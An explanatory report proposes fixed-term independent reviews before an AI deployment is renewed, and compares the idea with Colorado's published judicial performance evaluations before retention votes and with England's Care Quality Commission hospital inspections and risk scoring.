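# Independent public ratings of AI systems before their deployment is renewed

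## What it means to rate an AI system before renewing its deployment

An organisation that deploys an AI system can approve it indefinitely or for a fixed period. If the period is fixed, an independent body can examine how the system performed and publish a conclusion before anyone decides whether to renew the approval. Judges in Colorado and new medicines in Europe go through a similar process. No jurisdiction appears to apply the full process to the most capable AI models.

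*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) adopts the definition of an *AI system* from the OECD, an intergovernmental policy organisation. Under that definition, an AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. *Deployment* means putting such a system to use in a stated setting, including the developer's own internal use. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several laws set the threshold at more than 10^26 training operations, while the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) uses capability as the criterion, without a numerical threshold.

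### The five parts of the design

The design has five parts: a fixed deployment term, a standing review body, evidence from the system's use, a published finding on whether the system is fit to stay in use, and an authority, separate from the reviewers, that decides whether to renew the deployment. An invented example shows how these parts work together.

Suppose a hospital buys a triage assistant, software that reads a nurse's notes on each new emergency patient and suggests how urgently a doctor should see them. The hospital's board approves it for two years, for adults only, with a nurse making the final call. Four months before the approval runs out, a national review body surveys the nurses and collects the logs, complaints, incident reports and outcomes of patients whom the assistant ranked as low priority. It learns that the supplier replaced the underlying model in month fourteen,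 that nurses have since overruled the assistant more often for elderly patients with vague symptoms, and that the night shift has been using it for children. The body publishes a finding that the assistant is fit for adults under 75 and unfit for older patients until the supplier repairs and retests it, and that there is too little evidence to judge it for children. The board renews the approval for one year for adults under 75 and stops all other use. The board could have decided differently, although the finding would still have been public, and if it had done nothing, the approval would have lapsed.

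A *term* is the fixed period for which someone grants a deployment, an approval or an office, and *renewal* is the decision to let it continue when that period ends. Setting a term means that somebody has to find a reason to keep the system running, rather than a reason to stop it. Srivastava (2026) proposes *R-BED*, a method for authorising AI systems in which every authorisation names an authoriser, a date and an expiry, and an expired authorisation counts as none. The suggested maximum term is 90 days for the systems that need the closest monitoring and a year for those that raise the least concern. Srivastava calls these figures illustrative, and nobody has yet tested the method in practice.

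A *standing review body* is a permanent organisation that assesses many systems or people over time under published rules. Because it is permanent, it can compare one hospital's assistant with another's, and this year's with last year's. There is less agreement about how independent the body must be. Kim and colleagues define a third party as someone external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. An auditor from another department of the same company would seem to meet that definition. Srivastava's strictest level requires an external party with no commercial dependence on the outcome. Much of the current American debate is about the *independent verification organization* (IVO), a private body that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems or developers. Several US states passed laws on such bodies in 2026.

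The evidence comes from three sources. The *operating record* consists of the logs, outcomes, complaints and other data that accumulate while a system is in use. An *incident report* is an account of a harmful or nearly harmful event, filed with the operator, the review body or a regulator. The World Internet Conference defines an AI incident by its harmful consequences, which excludes near misses, such as an error that a nurse catches in time. A *practitioner survey* asks structured questions of the people who work with the system or person under review. When Kim and colleagues tested their assessment method on a public agency's housing-allocation tool, three of the seven people they interviewed were end-users. They interviewed no end-users in their other trial, on a private firm's document-tagging tool.

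The record can be hard to obtain. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Michigan's unemployment insurance agency relied on an outside software company to answer data requests about its algorithmic system. When the state's auditors asked for data, the agency failed to supply a credible, complete and timely set, which weakened the audits.

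A *fitness finding* is the body's stated conclusion on whether a system or person meets the standard for continued use. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the public a structured statement of what the evaluators assessed, the overall result and its limits, and giving the full report to the company and the body that oversees the evaluators. They also want "insufficient evidence" to count as a proper result, because otherwise an operator whose logs show problems would do best to withhold them. Kim and colleagues include the same safeguard in their four-step grade for a whole system, in which the first step means that the assessors had inadequate access.

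The *deciding authority* is whoever makes the renewal decision, whether voters, a council, a regulator, a buyer or the developer. It is separate from the review body because it has more to consider. The reviewers judge whether the assistant meets the standard, while the hospital board must also consider its cost, what would replace it, and how much risk the hospital will accept. Srivastava keeps the test result, the assessment of the evidence and the decision in separate records so that a good test score can't be treated as permission. The drawback of this separation is that the deciding authority can ignore the reviewers' finding.

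### Model, system and deployment

A *model* is the trained component, such as a large language model. A *system* is a model plus everything around it, which in Srivastava's account includes prompts, tools, permissions, data sources and safeguards. A *deployment* is that system used in one place, for one purpose, by particular people. One language model might be part of the triage assistant, a tool that drafts discharge letters and a chatbot on the hospital's website.

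Srivastava's arithmetic makes it clear why a finding on a model doesn't settle the matter for a system. For one kind of failure, the expected loss per use is

P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average severity of the harm.

Srivastava gives invented figures for an AI agent that fails in 4 percent of sessions. With nothing to contain the failures, 80 percent of them cause harm, with an average loss of 60 units, so the expected loss is 0.04 × 0.80 × 60 = 1.92 units per session. With a server-side check that the model cannot influence, only 1 percent of failures cause harm, though these are larger, with an average loss of 70 units. The expected loss falls to 0.028 units per session, almost seventy times smaller, even though the agent fails just as often. Testing the model alone helps estimate how often it fails, but not how many failures cause harm or how large the losses are. It also misses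 the harm a system causes when it works exactly as its designers intended.

The setting in which an AI system is used matters as much as its safeguards. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) cites a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues of models that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The models' performance varied between hospitals, and there was evidence that they could exploit features peculiar to the hospital an image came from. Good results in a deployment also don't establish that the model performs well by itself. If patients do well where doctors use a diagnostic assistant, that result depends on the model, the doctors and the workflow together, and the doctors may have been correcting the model's mistakes.

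Kalkar and colleagues conclude that a finding should apply only to the version, uses and conditions that the evaluators examined. A new version of the model therefore needs to be evaluated again. The same model might screen job applicants and draft emails, and perhaps only the screening needs an independent evaluation.

### Tests, audits, certificates, licences and ratings

Several familiar instruments overlap with a renewal review. In their usual forms they differ as follows.

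| Instrument | What it establishes | When | Effect on the deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before release | How a system performs on chosen cases | Before use | The developer or buyer launches, changes or drops it |
| Audit against a checklist | Whether a system or company meets listed criteria | Once or at intervals | Often none directly |
| Certificate | That a product or organisation met a standard on a given date | At issue, sometimes again later | Buyers may rely on it |
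| Licence | That a public authority permits an activity | Before the activity, sometimes with renewal | Acting without it is unlawful |
| Consumer rating | How a product compares with its rivals | Whenever the rater chooses | Buyers may switch |
| Renewal review | Whether one deployment is fit for a further term | Before the term ends | It stops unless the deciding authority renews it |

Renewal reviews overlap with audits and licensing. A review may well include an audit, and when a regulator makes the decision, renewal is much like renewing a licence. The word "licence" also causes confusion in the IVO debate, because in most of those proposals the evaluators receive the licence, and an AI system could run for years without one.

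"Audit" has the least fixed meaning of these terms. Kim and colleagues reserve it for a check on a system's outcomes, usually after deployment, and use "assurance" for work that also covers how people built and run the system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses "auditing" for both kinds of work. In that paper, auditing combines verification of developers' safety and security claims with ongoing evaluation of their systems and practices against standards.

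### What evidence from use can add

Testing a model alone can miss problems that arise when people use it. Mukundan and colleagues describe a preregistered experiment by Bean and colleagues (2026) in which 1,298 participants worked through ten medical scenarios. Participants who used a language model identified the relevant conditions less accurately than a control group using its usual resources, even though the models had done well when the researchers tested them alone. Participants left out information, the models misinterpreted what participants wrote, and participants did not always follow good advice.

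A deployed system also handles enough cases to show whether its failures are rare. If a system gets through 299 independent trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95 percent confidence that it fails less than 1 percent of the time. Lowering that limit to 0.1 percent takes 2,995 trials without a failure. An emergency department with 200 arrivals a day sees that many patients in about fifteen days, though the calculation only works if someone would notice a failure. These are also the patients the assistant will actually meet, whereas a tester before release has to guess at the mix.

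Kalkar and colleagues observe that organisations frequently don't collect information about what happens once an AI system is in use. Srivastava treats observed harm as a lower bound on true harm, and a lack of observed harm as an unresolved question. Methods for monitoring deployed AI are also immature. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops on the subject in 2025, and NIST (2026), the standards institute that houses the center, reported repeated calls for guidance on field studies and incident monitoring. Of the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference assessed, fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

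A more basic objection is that evidence from use arrives after the harm. That may be tolerable for a triage assistant, whose errors mostly affect individuals and can often be corrected. It isn't tolerable for harms that spread widely and are hard to reverse. For those, the World Internet Conference calls for tests of dangerous capabilities before deployment, which a renewal review can supplement but not replace.

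### Why set a date when monitoring never stops

A review every two years does a different job from software that monitors a system every minute. According to Srivastava, automated monitoring establishes whether a measure has crossed a threshold set in advance. It does not establish that the safeguards work, and it misses anything for which nobody thought to set a threshold, such as the night shift's use of the assistant for children.

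A *triggered review* starts after an event, such as a serious incident or a large update. This addresses the most obvious objection to fixed dates, that a supplier who replaces the model fourteen months into a two-year approval would not face a review for another ten months. But twenty small updates may each be too minor to trigger a review and still add up to a different system. Srivastava admits that the method does not model this and advises a limit on cumulative change. Fixed dates also address this problem, though more crudely, by requiring a review even if nothing seems to have gone wrong.

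In aviation, the DO-330 standard covers software tools that engineers use in certifying aircraft. If a tool's operating environment changes, the tool must qualify again unless the applicant proves that the new environment is equivalent. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) contrasts this with the system prompts and policies that govern AI systems, which by default have "implicit permanent validity". The paper is only indirect evidence about deployments because it concerns documents, has one author and argues for a particular framework.

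### An idea without a single author

Most AI systems now go into use with no fixed term, and their operators can keep running them until a supplier withdraws the product, a contract ends or something goes badly wrong. Developers can influence the terms of most independent checks, where these happen at all. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that this includes the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information.

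The alternative combines parts of several proposals, and those parts don't fit together exactly. Srivastava proposes expiry dates and renewal, and Kalkar and colleagues propose an independent evaluator and a public statement. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes certificates that an authority could suspend or revoke after a serious incident or a change beyond the approved scope.

In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, asked the public how to hold AI developers and users to account, and it published its report in March 2024. In the chapter *AI System Evaluations* (2024), NTIA recommended compulsory audits for designated high-risk systems, as far as regulators' powers allowed, and evaluation of some systems both before release and on an ongoing basis. A law firm's summary, Wiley Connect's *New Report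 from NTIA Calls for More AI Regulation*, also lists national registries of high-risk deployments and incidents, and periodic substantiation of claims about deployed systems. Periodic substantiation is close to a renewal review, but it checks a company's claims without settling whether the system should keep running.

The arguments NTIA collected remain relevant. Commenters disagreed on whether independent audits were possible before anyone had agreed on criteria, and some warned of rote compliance and "audit-washing", or using weak audits to make a system look better than it is. In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), NTIA accepted that companies know their own systems best but thought they were likely to judge themselves leniently. An industry group objected that compulsory publication would make companies' internal assessments less thorough, a real concern for any scheme that depends on candid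 records. NTIA's list of questions for an auditor began with whether the system is fit for purpose in its intended, likely or actual deployment. By October 2026, the federal proposals for repeated independent assessment had not advanced beyond a discussion draft and a bill.

NTIA described accountability as a chain in which information feeds independent evaluation, and evaluation feeds consequences such as liability and regulation. The chain can break at any link, as easily in a courthouse or a hospital as in a software company. In each setting, one can find the break by asking the same five questions: who assesses the system, what evidence they use, what they publish, who makes the decision, and what happened afterward.

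## Judges in Colorado: published evaluations before a retention vote

Colorado's system for retaining judges has all five parts of the design. Judges serve fixed terms. Before a term ends, a permanent commission of volunteers gathers evidence about the judge's work and publishes a finding on whether the judge meets performance standards. In a *retention election*, voters then decide whether to keep the judge, who has no opponent. The state legislature created the commissions in 1988 to inform voters and help judges improve, according to the Colorado Office of Judicial Performance Evaluation's *Judicial Performance Fact Sheet*. This practice is called *judicial performance evaluation*, and several other states have versions of it.

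### Who sits on the commissions

Each of Colorado's 23 judicial districts has a commission of six non-lawyers and four lawyers that evaluates the district's trial judges. A State Commission of six non-lawyers and five lawyers evaluates the judges of the Supreme Court and the Court of Appeals and writes the rules that all the commissions follow. Members may serve at most two four-year terms.

| Who appoints | District commission | State Commission |
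|---|---|---|
| Chief justice | 2 lawyers | 2 lawyers |
| Governor | 2 non-lawyers | 1 lawyer, 2 non-lawyers |
| Speaker of the House | 1 lawyer, 1 non-lawyer | 1 lawyer, 1 non-lawyer |
| President of the Senate | 1 lawyer, 1 non-lawyer | 1 lawyer, 1 non-lawyer |
| House minority leader | 1 non-lawyer | 1 non-lawyer |
| Senate minority leader | 1 non-lawyer | 1 non-lawyer |

No single official appoints more than three members of a commission, so a governor or a party would struggle to control one. But members still have ties to the people they evaluate. The chief justice picks two of the people who will evaluate the chief justice. The news site Colorado Politics reported in *Local party leaders, incoming judge among members of judicial performance commission* (2026) that one commission in the northeast of the state included an employee of the public defender, an assistant county attorney,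 a local Democratic leader and a leader of the Young Republicans. Another member was a finalist for a judgeship, which the governor gave him three days after the State Commission publicly faulted that commission's work. Nothing suggests that these ties affected a vote, but outsiders can't check, because the commissions publish only the number of votes on each side and keep their deliberations confidential.

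### From appointment to ballot

The governor appoints judges from a nominating commission's shortlist. A new judge serves a trial term of at least two years before a retention vote. Judges who are retained serve four more years on a county court, six on a district court or eight on the Court of Appeals, according to *Voters retain all Colorado judges including 3 justices* (Colorado Politics, 2024). Supreme Court justices serve ten more years.

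Within the first two years, the local commission must carry out an initial evaluation and give the results to the judge and the district's chief judge. The judge should therefore know about a problem well before voters do. The judge has ten days to respond or ask for a meeting. If the commission finds serious weaknesses, it can recommend an improvement plan.

The evaluation that voters see comes in the election year, and the commission must base it on several kinds of evidence. The state surveys lawyers, jurors, litigants, police, court employees, interpreters, probation and social services staff, crime victims and appellate judges. Commissioners watch the judge in court, read the judge's decisions and self-evaluation, and interview the judge. They also examine caseload statistics and reports on open cases, and they meet representatives of the district attorney or the public defender on request.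 They may hold public hearings and accept documents from anyone with an interest in the matter, but they must let the judge see everything they use.

A review of an AI system would need a similar mix of practitioner surveys and operating records. Colorado's evaluations are weakest on the equivalent of incident reports, such as a judge's disciplinary history. In 2024, Colorado Politics' *115 judges receive favorable recommendations for retention, 1 judge receives thumbs down* referred to earlier reporting that commissions generally didn't consider a judge's disciplinary history or full record on appeal. That year, only the commission for El Paso and Teller counties told voters whether each judge had a disciplinary record and had filed financial disclosures on time.

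State law limits what the commissioners may judge. Under the Colorado Revised Statutes' *Judicial performance evaluation criteria* (2026), evaluations "must only include" the listed criteria, which are integrity, legal knowledge, communication skills, temperament, administrative performance, and service to the profession and the public. For example, integrity covers impartiality and avoiding private contact with one side of a case, and administrative performance covers issuing orders without unnecessary delay. The list does not include whether voters would like the outcomes of a judge's cases.

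The commissioners then vote on whether the judge "meets performance standards" or "does not meet performance standards". A tie counts as meeting them. Commissions used to advise voters directly, with "Retain", "Do Not Retain" or "No Opinion". The state's fact sheet still prints that wording, but the 2024 and 2026 findings use the newer form, which leaves the decision to voters. In 2024, one commission voted 5–3 that Judge John Stenger met the standards, then recommended 6–2, in a separate vote the law didn't require, that voters keep him. If the same eight people voted both times, at least one thought he fell short but still wanted him to stay.

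The judge sees a draft and can write a short response, which voters see alongside the commission's narrative. A judge who thinks the local commission broke the rules can complain to the State Commission. The State Commission cannot overturn the local finding, but it can instruct the local commission, order changes to the narrative or publish its own. The state releases everything the day after the deadline for judges to declare that they will stand, and prints the results in the Blue Book, a voter guide that it mails before the election.

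### The findings of 2024 and 2026

In 2024, 116 judges stood for retention, and the commissions found that 115 of them met the standards (Colorado Office of Judicial Performance Evaluation, *2024 Judicial Performance Evaluation Statistical Report*, 2024). The exception was Angela Roff, a county judge in Garfield County. Her commission voted 4–3 against her, with three of its ten members not voting. It praised her integrity but found that her legal knowledge and administrative performance needed work. She replied that she closed cases at a relatively high rate and that no higher court had reversed her for misapplying the law. In Baca County, with two commissioners absent and two seats vacant, the vote on Judge Milla Lishchuk was 3–3, so she passed. If one of the commissioners who favoured her had also been absent, she would have failed. Voters kept all 116 judges.

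The 2026 round was harsher. Local commissions found that three of 123 judges did not meet the standards, Colorado Politics reported in *3 Colorado judges receive unfavorable retention recommendation* (2026). Another judge, JenniLynn Lawrence of Mesa County, passed on a 4–4 tie.

Commissioners voted unanimously to fail Jeremy Boyce, a county judge in Crowley County. They wrote that he issued orders late, involved himself improperly in plea negotiations and disregarded established law. They had raised problems with him at the interim stage, but saw one minor adjustment before his work got worse, despite help from two mentors. Boyce accepted the criticism and asked voters for another chance. In Pueblo County, commissioners voted 7–3 to fail William Alexander over concerns about rudeness, possible bias and private contact with one side in a case. He did not submit a response.

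Dina Christiansen became a district judge in northeastern Colorado in October 2024. The local commission broke the rules by never carrying out her initial evaluation. In spring 2026 it evaluated her for the ballot and voted 5–2 that she did not meet the standards. Lawyers had described her as dismissive or needlessly confrontational, and the commissioners thought some of her rulings were rushed or poorly researched. She complained to the State Commission, which read her decisions, watched her in court and voted 8–0 that she met the standards. It also recommended an improvement plan. For the first time, the State Commission published a narrative contradicting a local commission's, and voters received both.

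The State Commission's reasoning mixed fairness to the judge with her fitness for the job. It stressed that she had missed the chance to improve before the evaluation that voters would see. That is a good reason to give a judge more time, but it doesn't show that her rulings were well researched. The Colorado Accountability Project, a local politics blog, complained in *I'll be dipped* that the State Commission had stretched "meets performance standards" too far by attaching an improvement plan. A finding such as "not enough evidence after a fair process" might have described the situation better, but "No Opinion" was part of the old wording.

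Voters rejected three judges that November, and a fourth, who had a negative evaluation, resigned before the election, according to a report by the news site Complete Colorado, quoted in the Colorado Accountability Project's *Three judges were not retained at the last election* (2026). Christiansen lost by 16 points. The commissions had issued only three negative evaluations, so if one of those judges resigned, at least one of the three whom voters rejected had passed.

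### Who answers the surveys

Zimmerman (2026) reported in *Judges are on the ballot* that typically fewer than 5 percent of people respond to the public survey. This creates a problem beyond ordinary sampling error, because the people who answer may differ from those who don't.

A judge's survey results can depend heavily on who responds. In an invented example, 1,000 people have appeared before a judge and 100 of them have a serious complaint. If 10 percent of the people with complaints and 4 percent of the others respond, the state receives 46 answers, of which 22 percent are complaints. If people with complaints are afraid to respond, so that only 2 percent of them do, compared with 5 percent of the others, the state receives 47 answers, of which 4 percent are complaints. The same number of people have complaints in both cases and the response rate is almost the same, but the share of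 answers that are complaints is about five times higher in the first survey.

Both kinds of distortion are plausible. A litigant who has just lost custody of a child has a strong motive to respond, while a lawyer who will appear before the same judge next week has a motive to stay silent or be kind. The state makes the survey voluntary and promises confidentiality, as in the questionnaire for the 2025 cycle (Colorado Office of Judicial Performance Evaluation, *CO OJPE Attorney and Non Attorney 2025 Cycle*), but a judge in a small county might still guess who wrote a comment.

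Even surveys of lawyers can draw too few responses to be reliable. *Decision '24* (2024), published by the opinionated local news site Rocky Mountain Voice, quoted the official counts for one appeals judge. In the judge's 2023 review, 96 lawyers responded, and 7 percent thought the judge fell short. In 2024, 17 responded and the figure was 6 percent, which is one lawyer. In Boyce's case, the commission called the survey data insufficient and didn't publish it.

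Lawyers may also rate some judges more harshly than others for the same work. Rebecca Gill, Sylvia Lazos and Mallory Waters tested this in *Are Judicial Performance Evaluations Fair to Women and Minorities?* (2011), using lawyers' survey ratings of judges in Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas. They found that women and minority judges scored significantly lower, and that differences in objective measures of performance didn't explain the gap. This doesn't prove prejudice, because no set of measures captures everything that makes a good judge. But a body that averages such scores will reproduce the gap in its findings.

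Professional interests may also bias the evaluations, because prosecutors and public defenders know the judges best and each side benefits from a judge who leans its way. In Pueblo in 2026, the commission was divided over three former public defenders, one of whom failed, and unanimously passed a former prosecutor. Its criticisms of the three included lenient sentencing and a lack of impartiality. Those judges may have favoured defendants, but four judges are too few to tell, and an outsider can't work out how much of the criticism came from prosecutors. Two years earlier, a different commission was concerned that a judge seemed to favour the prosecution.

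The programme's defenders reply that the survey is only one source. Zimmerman quotes the deputy director of the state's evaluation office saying so, and the 2026 findings offer some support. Christiansen's local commission failed her partly because of the quality of her rulings, and she objected that 93 percent of the lawyers and 82 percent of the non-lawyers in her survey thought she met the standards. Boyce's commission had no usable survey figures and reached a unanimous finding from direct observation, feedback and other reports. The commissioners evidently do more than add up scores, and their discretion can correct a biased survey or introduce biases of their own.

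Utah relies more on courtroom observation. Its evaluation commission sends trained observers into courtrooms and publishes performance information from surveys and observations, as its director explained in KPCW's *Judicial commission offers voter guide on state judges* (2026). Observers have no stake in the case and no reason to fear the judge. However, they attend only some hearings, and judges may behave better when they know someone is watching. Training can teach observers to look for the same behaviours, but they may still rate a stern woman and a stern man differently. Colorado's protections are mostly procedural, namely the initial evaluation, the judge's access to the evidence and the right to respond.

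### Why almost every judge passes

A pass rate of 99 percent has several possible explanations. Weak judges may leave before the vote, or the commissions that evaluate judges may be too lenient. Most of the judges may also be good at their jobs, since a nominating commission screened them before the governor appointed them.

Judges can leave quietly because they see a draft of their evaluation before the deadline for declaring that they will stand, while the public sees the findings only after that deadline. Colorado Politics notes that no public record exists of judges who retire to avoid a bad evaluation. Its article *Judicial performance evaluations released, Montezuma County judge disciplined* (2026) lists one district judge who was leaving instead of facing his first retention election, but gives no reason for his departure.

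The state's 2024 figures limit how much these late departures can explain. Of 130 judges eligible to stand, the commissions evaluated 120, and 116 stood. If all four judges who left after an evaluation had failed it, the failure rate would have been 5 in 120, or about 4 percent, instead of 1 in 116. Even if all 14 eligible judges who didn't stand would have failed, the rate would have been 15 in 130, or under 12 percent. This calculation leaves out judges who left earlier in their terms, perhaps after a poor initial evaluation.

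There is better evidence that the commissions are lenient. In Pueblo, the commission wrote that Judge Tayler Thomas "continues to lack impartiality" but still voted 7–3 that Thomas met the standards, although impartiality is part of the first criterion. In 2024, the State Commission warned that Jerry Jones, a Court of Appeals judge since 2006, could appear adversarial and discourteous, and his 2008 and 2016 evaluations had contained similar criticism. He passed, and voters kept him. The rule on ties also favours the judge.

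This leniency may be reasonable. The commissioners weigh six criteria together, and a brusque judge who knows the law may be better than their replacement. But because the finding has only two possible values, Jones gets the same one as a judge with no criticisms, and voters have to read the narratives to find the difference.

Alaska's officials favour the explanation that recommendations against judges are rare because the judges are good. In 2026 the Alaska Judicial Council recommended that voters remove two judges, its first such recommendations since 2014. The council's director, Susanne DiPietro, credited rigorous vetting before appointment for their rarity, in KYUK's *Alaska voters fire two Kenai judges, following judicial council's recommendation* (2026). The same council does both the vetting and the later evaluations, so it has some reason to think well of its earlier choices, and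 it could give the same explanation if its evaluations were lenient.

Colorado could separate these explanations with fairly little effort. It could publish, without names, how many judges left after receiving a negative draft. It could compare the later disciplinary records, reversals and delays of judges who passed narrowly with those of judges who passed unanimously. It could give a sample of files to a second commission that doesn't know how the first one voted. Christiansen's case came close to such a test by accident. The two commissions disagreed completely, but the State Commission knew what the local commission had found and was making allowance for the missed initial evaluation.

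The effects on judges' work are equally hard to measure. In El Paso County, Judge Samorreyan Burney completed an improvement plan for courtroom administration and communication, and her commission then voted unanimously to pass her. Boyce got worse after his feedback, and Jones received much the same complaint for sixteen years. These are anecdotes, and nobody knows how Burney would have done without the plan.

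### What voters do with the findings

The most direct evidence about voters comes from *2024 Colorado Voter Knowledge Assessment* (Pan and Kelley, 2025). Their firm surveyed 423 registered voters by telephone and online in December 2024, a month after the election. Fifty-three percent had heard of the evaluations, up from 49 percent in 2022 and 45 percent in 2020. The results are unweighted, so they may not represent all Colorado voters, and the state's evaluation office commissioned the survey and wrote the questions.

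The headline figures for use are higher, but they leave out most of the sample. The firm asked only the 175 people who remembered the evaluations and had received the Blue Book whether they had used it to review the evaluations. Seventy-four percent said yes, which is about 130 people, or 31 percent of the sample. Another 18 percent volunteered "somewhat". Of the 210 people who knew of the evaluations, 65 percent said they had relied on the commissions' information when voting, or about 32 percent of the whole sample. People may also overstate how carefully they prepared to vote.

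A negative evaluation can be enough to remove a judge even if only three voters in ten follow it. In 2022, Russell Klein, a district judge in the suburbs west of Denver, won with just under 70 percent of the vote, according to the Colorado Secretary of State's *2022 General Election Results*. If a judge with the same support received a negative finding, and 30 percent of voters followed it while the rest voted as before, the judge's share would fall to 0.7 × 70 = 49 percent. More than a quarter of the people who returned a ballot in Klein's district skipped the question about him. If people who read the evaluations are less likely to skip it, they have even more influence on the result.

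From 1990 to 2024, Colorado voters kept 1,898 of 1,914 judges, or 99.2 percent. They kept 99.7 percent of those with a "Retain" recommendation and 63.6 percent of those with "Do Not Retain". From 2018 to 2024, they kept 40 percent of the judges who did not meet performance standards, but that seems to be only two judges out of five. The findings may not have caused all of the large gap between judges with good and bad evaluations, because a judge who is rude to litigants for six years also gets a bad local reputation.

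Election results elsewhere in November 2026 were similar, with exceptions. In early returns, both of the Alaska judges were losing, by 16 and 18 points. Gehrke (2026) reported in *Despite being targeted by conservatives, voters keep Utah Justice Jill Pohlman* that 56 Utah judges were winning and one, who had received a negative evaluation, was losing by 54 to 46 percent. Pohlman, a Supreme Court justice whom conservative Republicans had campaigned against, had close to 80 percent.

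Nebraska's lawyers had much less influence. The state bar association polls lawyers on the judges they appear before, and only 38.5 percent wanted to keep Judge Cindy Volkmer. She had 75 percent of the vote in the early count, as Wendling (2026) reported in *48 Nebraska judges all leading up-or-down votes to stay in office*. A bar poll is only a survey, whereas Colorado's commissions also observe judges, interview them and issue an official finding. Perhaps voters didn't trust the lawyers, or few voters saw the poll.

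In Arizona, parties and campaign groups circulated their own lists of judges to reject. Three judges whom both Republican and Democratic groups opposed lost their seats, according to *Arizona judge ousters spur push for judicial election reform* (2026). One of them, Anni Hill Foster of the Court of Appeals, lost by about 4,200 votes out of more than a million. Some Republicans objected to her rulings in two election cases, while progressive groups objected to her earlier work as the governor's lawyer. Colorado's criteria leave out such objections, but in Pan and Kelley's survey, 39 percent of the people who answered a question about what else they would like to know asked for judges' positions on particular issues.

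Courts still need someone to hear cases after voters reject a judge. The two Alaska judges can stay for 90 days after the election. The council expects to nominate candidates around May, and the court system can call on retired judges to fill in until the governor appoints replacements.

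## Hospitals in England: inspection ratings built on records, incidents and surveys

When voters reject a judge, retired judges can hear the cases for a few months. A large hospital has no such substitute, so England doesn't put its hospitals up for renewal. Instead, a permanent regulator, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), inspects them, publishes grades and can act against the worst hospitals. Each grade stands until CQC replaces it.

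CQC's system therefore has most of the parts of a renewal review, but no fixed term. CQC both judges hospitals and can restrict or prosecute them, while Colorado keeps these two jobs separate. CQC began work in 2009 and regulates family doctors and care homes as well as hospitals. Most of the research on its ratings concerns *trusts*, the public bodies in the National Health Service (NHS) that each run one or more hospitals.

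### What inspectors ask and what they look at

Until 2013, two to five inspectors spent two or three days at a trust and checked it against 28 essential standards, according to *The effect of external inspections on safety in acute hospitals* (Castro-Avila, Bloor and Thompson, 2019). Critics thought this method missed unacceptable care. CQC replaced it with larger and more expert teams, who assess whether each service is safe, effective, caring, responsive to people's needs and well led. The possible grades are Outstanding, Good, Requires Improvement and Inadequate.

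CQC draws on inspectors' observations, on routine data such as death rates and waiting times, on complaints and whistleblowers' reports, and on national surveys of patients and NHS staff. *Review into the operational effectiveness of the Care Quality Commission* (Dash, 2024), a review for the government, describes how the framework that CQC introduced in 2023 organises this evidence. The framework has 34 statements about good care and six kinds of evidence: the experience of patients, of staff and of partner organisations, what inspectors observe, the provider's processes, and the outcomes of care. Inspectors don't use every statement and every kind of evidence each time, and by July 2024 the average assessment covered nine of the 34 statements.

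National patient surveys reach many people but are less useful for finding out why something went wrong. CQC discards survey results for any site with fewer than 30 respondents. Interviews during a visit can reveal the reason for a problem, but hospitals complained to Dash that inspectors might speak to a few dozen patients out of hundreds of thousands, and they had the same worry about interviews with staff.

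Incident reports are harder to interpret, because a hospital with few of them may be safe or may be discouraging its staff from reporting. CQC has tried to allow for this by publishing a measure of possible underreporting at each trust and a grade for the trust's reporting culture, both of which Castro-Avila and colleagues took from its website. An AI operator that filed no incident reports would need similar scrutiny.

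Outcomes are the weakest part of the evidence. Dash found that CQC did not use a national programme's data on deaths, infections and readmissions in more than 40 specialties. In hospital and specialist assessments between December 2023 and July 2024, 63 percent of the statements that inspectors considered concerned safety and 9 percent concerned effectiveness. During those assessments, inspectors never considered whether the service was caring.

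Hospitals can also prepare for a visit. *Accounting for failure*, a study of healthcare regulation, quotes an informant who called this "the Queen Mother approach", in which hospitals rolled out the red carpet and gave unpresentable people the day off. CQC's predecessor made unannounced visits partly to avoid this. Under the 2013 system, trusts had 16 to 20 weeks' notice of the main inspection, although inspectors could return unannounced.

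### From one service to an overall grade

After the 2013 reform, inspectors graded individual services, such as maternity or emergency care. CQC then used an algorithm to combine these grades into a grade for each hospital, and a similar one to combine the hospital grades into a grade for the trust. *Intelligent Monitoring?* (Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues, 2016) noted that CQC published the results but not the rules for combining them. Eight years later, providers described the calculation to Dash as a "magic box", and some inspectors admitted they didn't understand it either.

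CQC has since stopped giving trusts an overall grade. It now grades only leadership for the trust as a whole, while services and individual hospitals keep their grades, according to Healthcare Management's *CQC confirms scrapping of overall trust ratings*.

After a poor inspection, CQC can demand changes, issue a warning notice, alter the conditions of a trust's registration, or prosecute its board. It can also recommend *special measures*, a regime for trusts whose managers can't fix serious problems alone. Many other organisations can act on the same finding, including some that CQC never deals with. Dash heard that local authorities might refuse to contract with a badly rated care home, and that banks might refuse to lend to it.

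These grades are much harsher than Colorado's. Of the 103 inspections that Griffiths and colleagues studied, 82 ended in one of the two lower grades, whereas Colorado's commissions failed one judge in 116 in 2024. Perhaps English hospitals are worse at their job than Colorado judges, but a four-point scale also lets inspectors criticise a hospital without calling for its removal. Colorado's commissioners couldn't easily do the same with a judge.

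### Whether routine records predict what inspectors find

Inspections are expensive, and CQC had about 1,400 inspectors for more than 30,000 providers. If routine data could identify the worst hospitals, inspectors could go there first and visit the others less often. A body that reviewed AI systems would be similarly tempted to watch the logs and investigate only the deployments that looked bad.

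CQC built a tool for this purpose, called Intelligent Monitoring, which Griffiths and colleagues tested. It used about 150 indicators, including death rates, waiting times, survey results, whistleblowers' reports and the share of staff who had a flu vaccination. Each indicator scored 0 for no evidence of risk, 1 for risk or 2 for elevated risk. A trust's overall risk score was

R = 100% × (sum of its scores) / (2 × number of indicators that applied to it).

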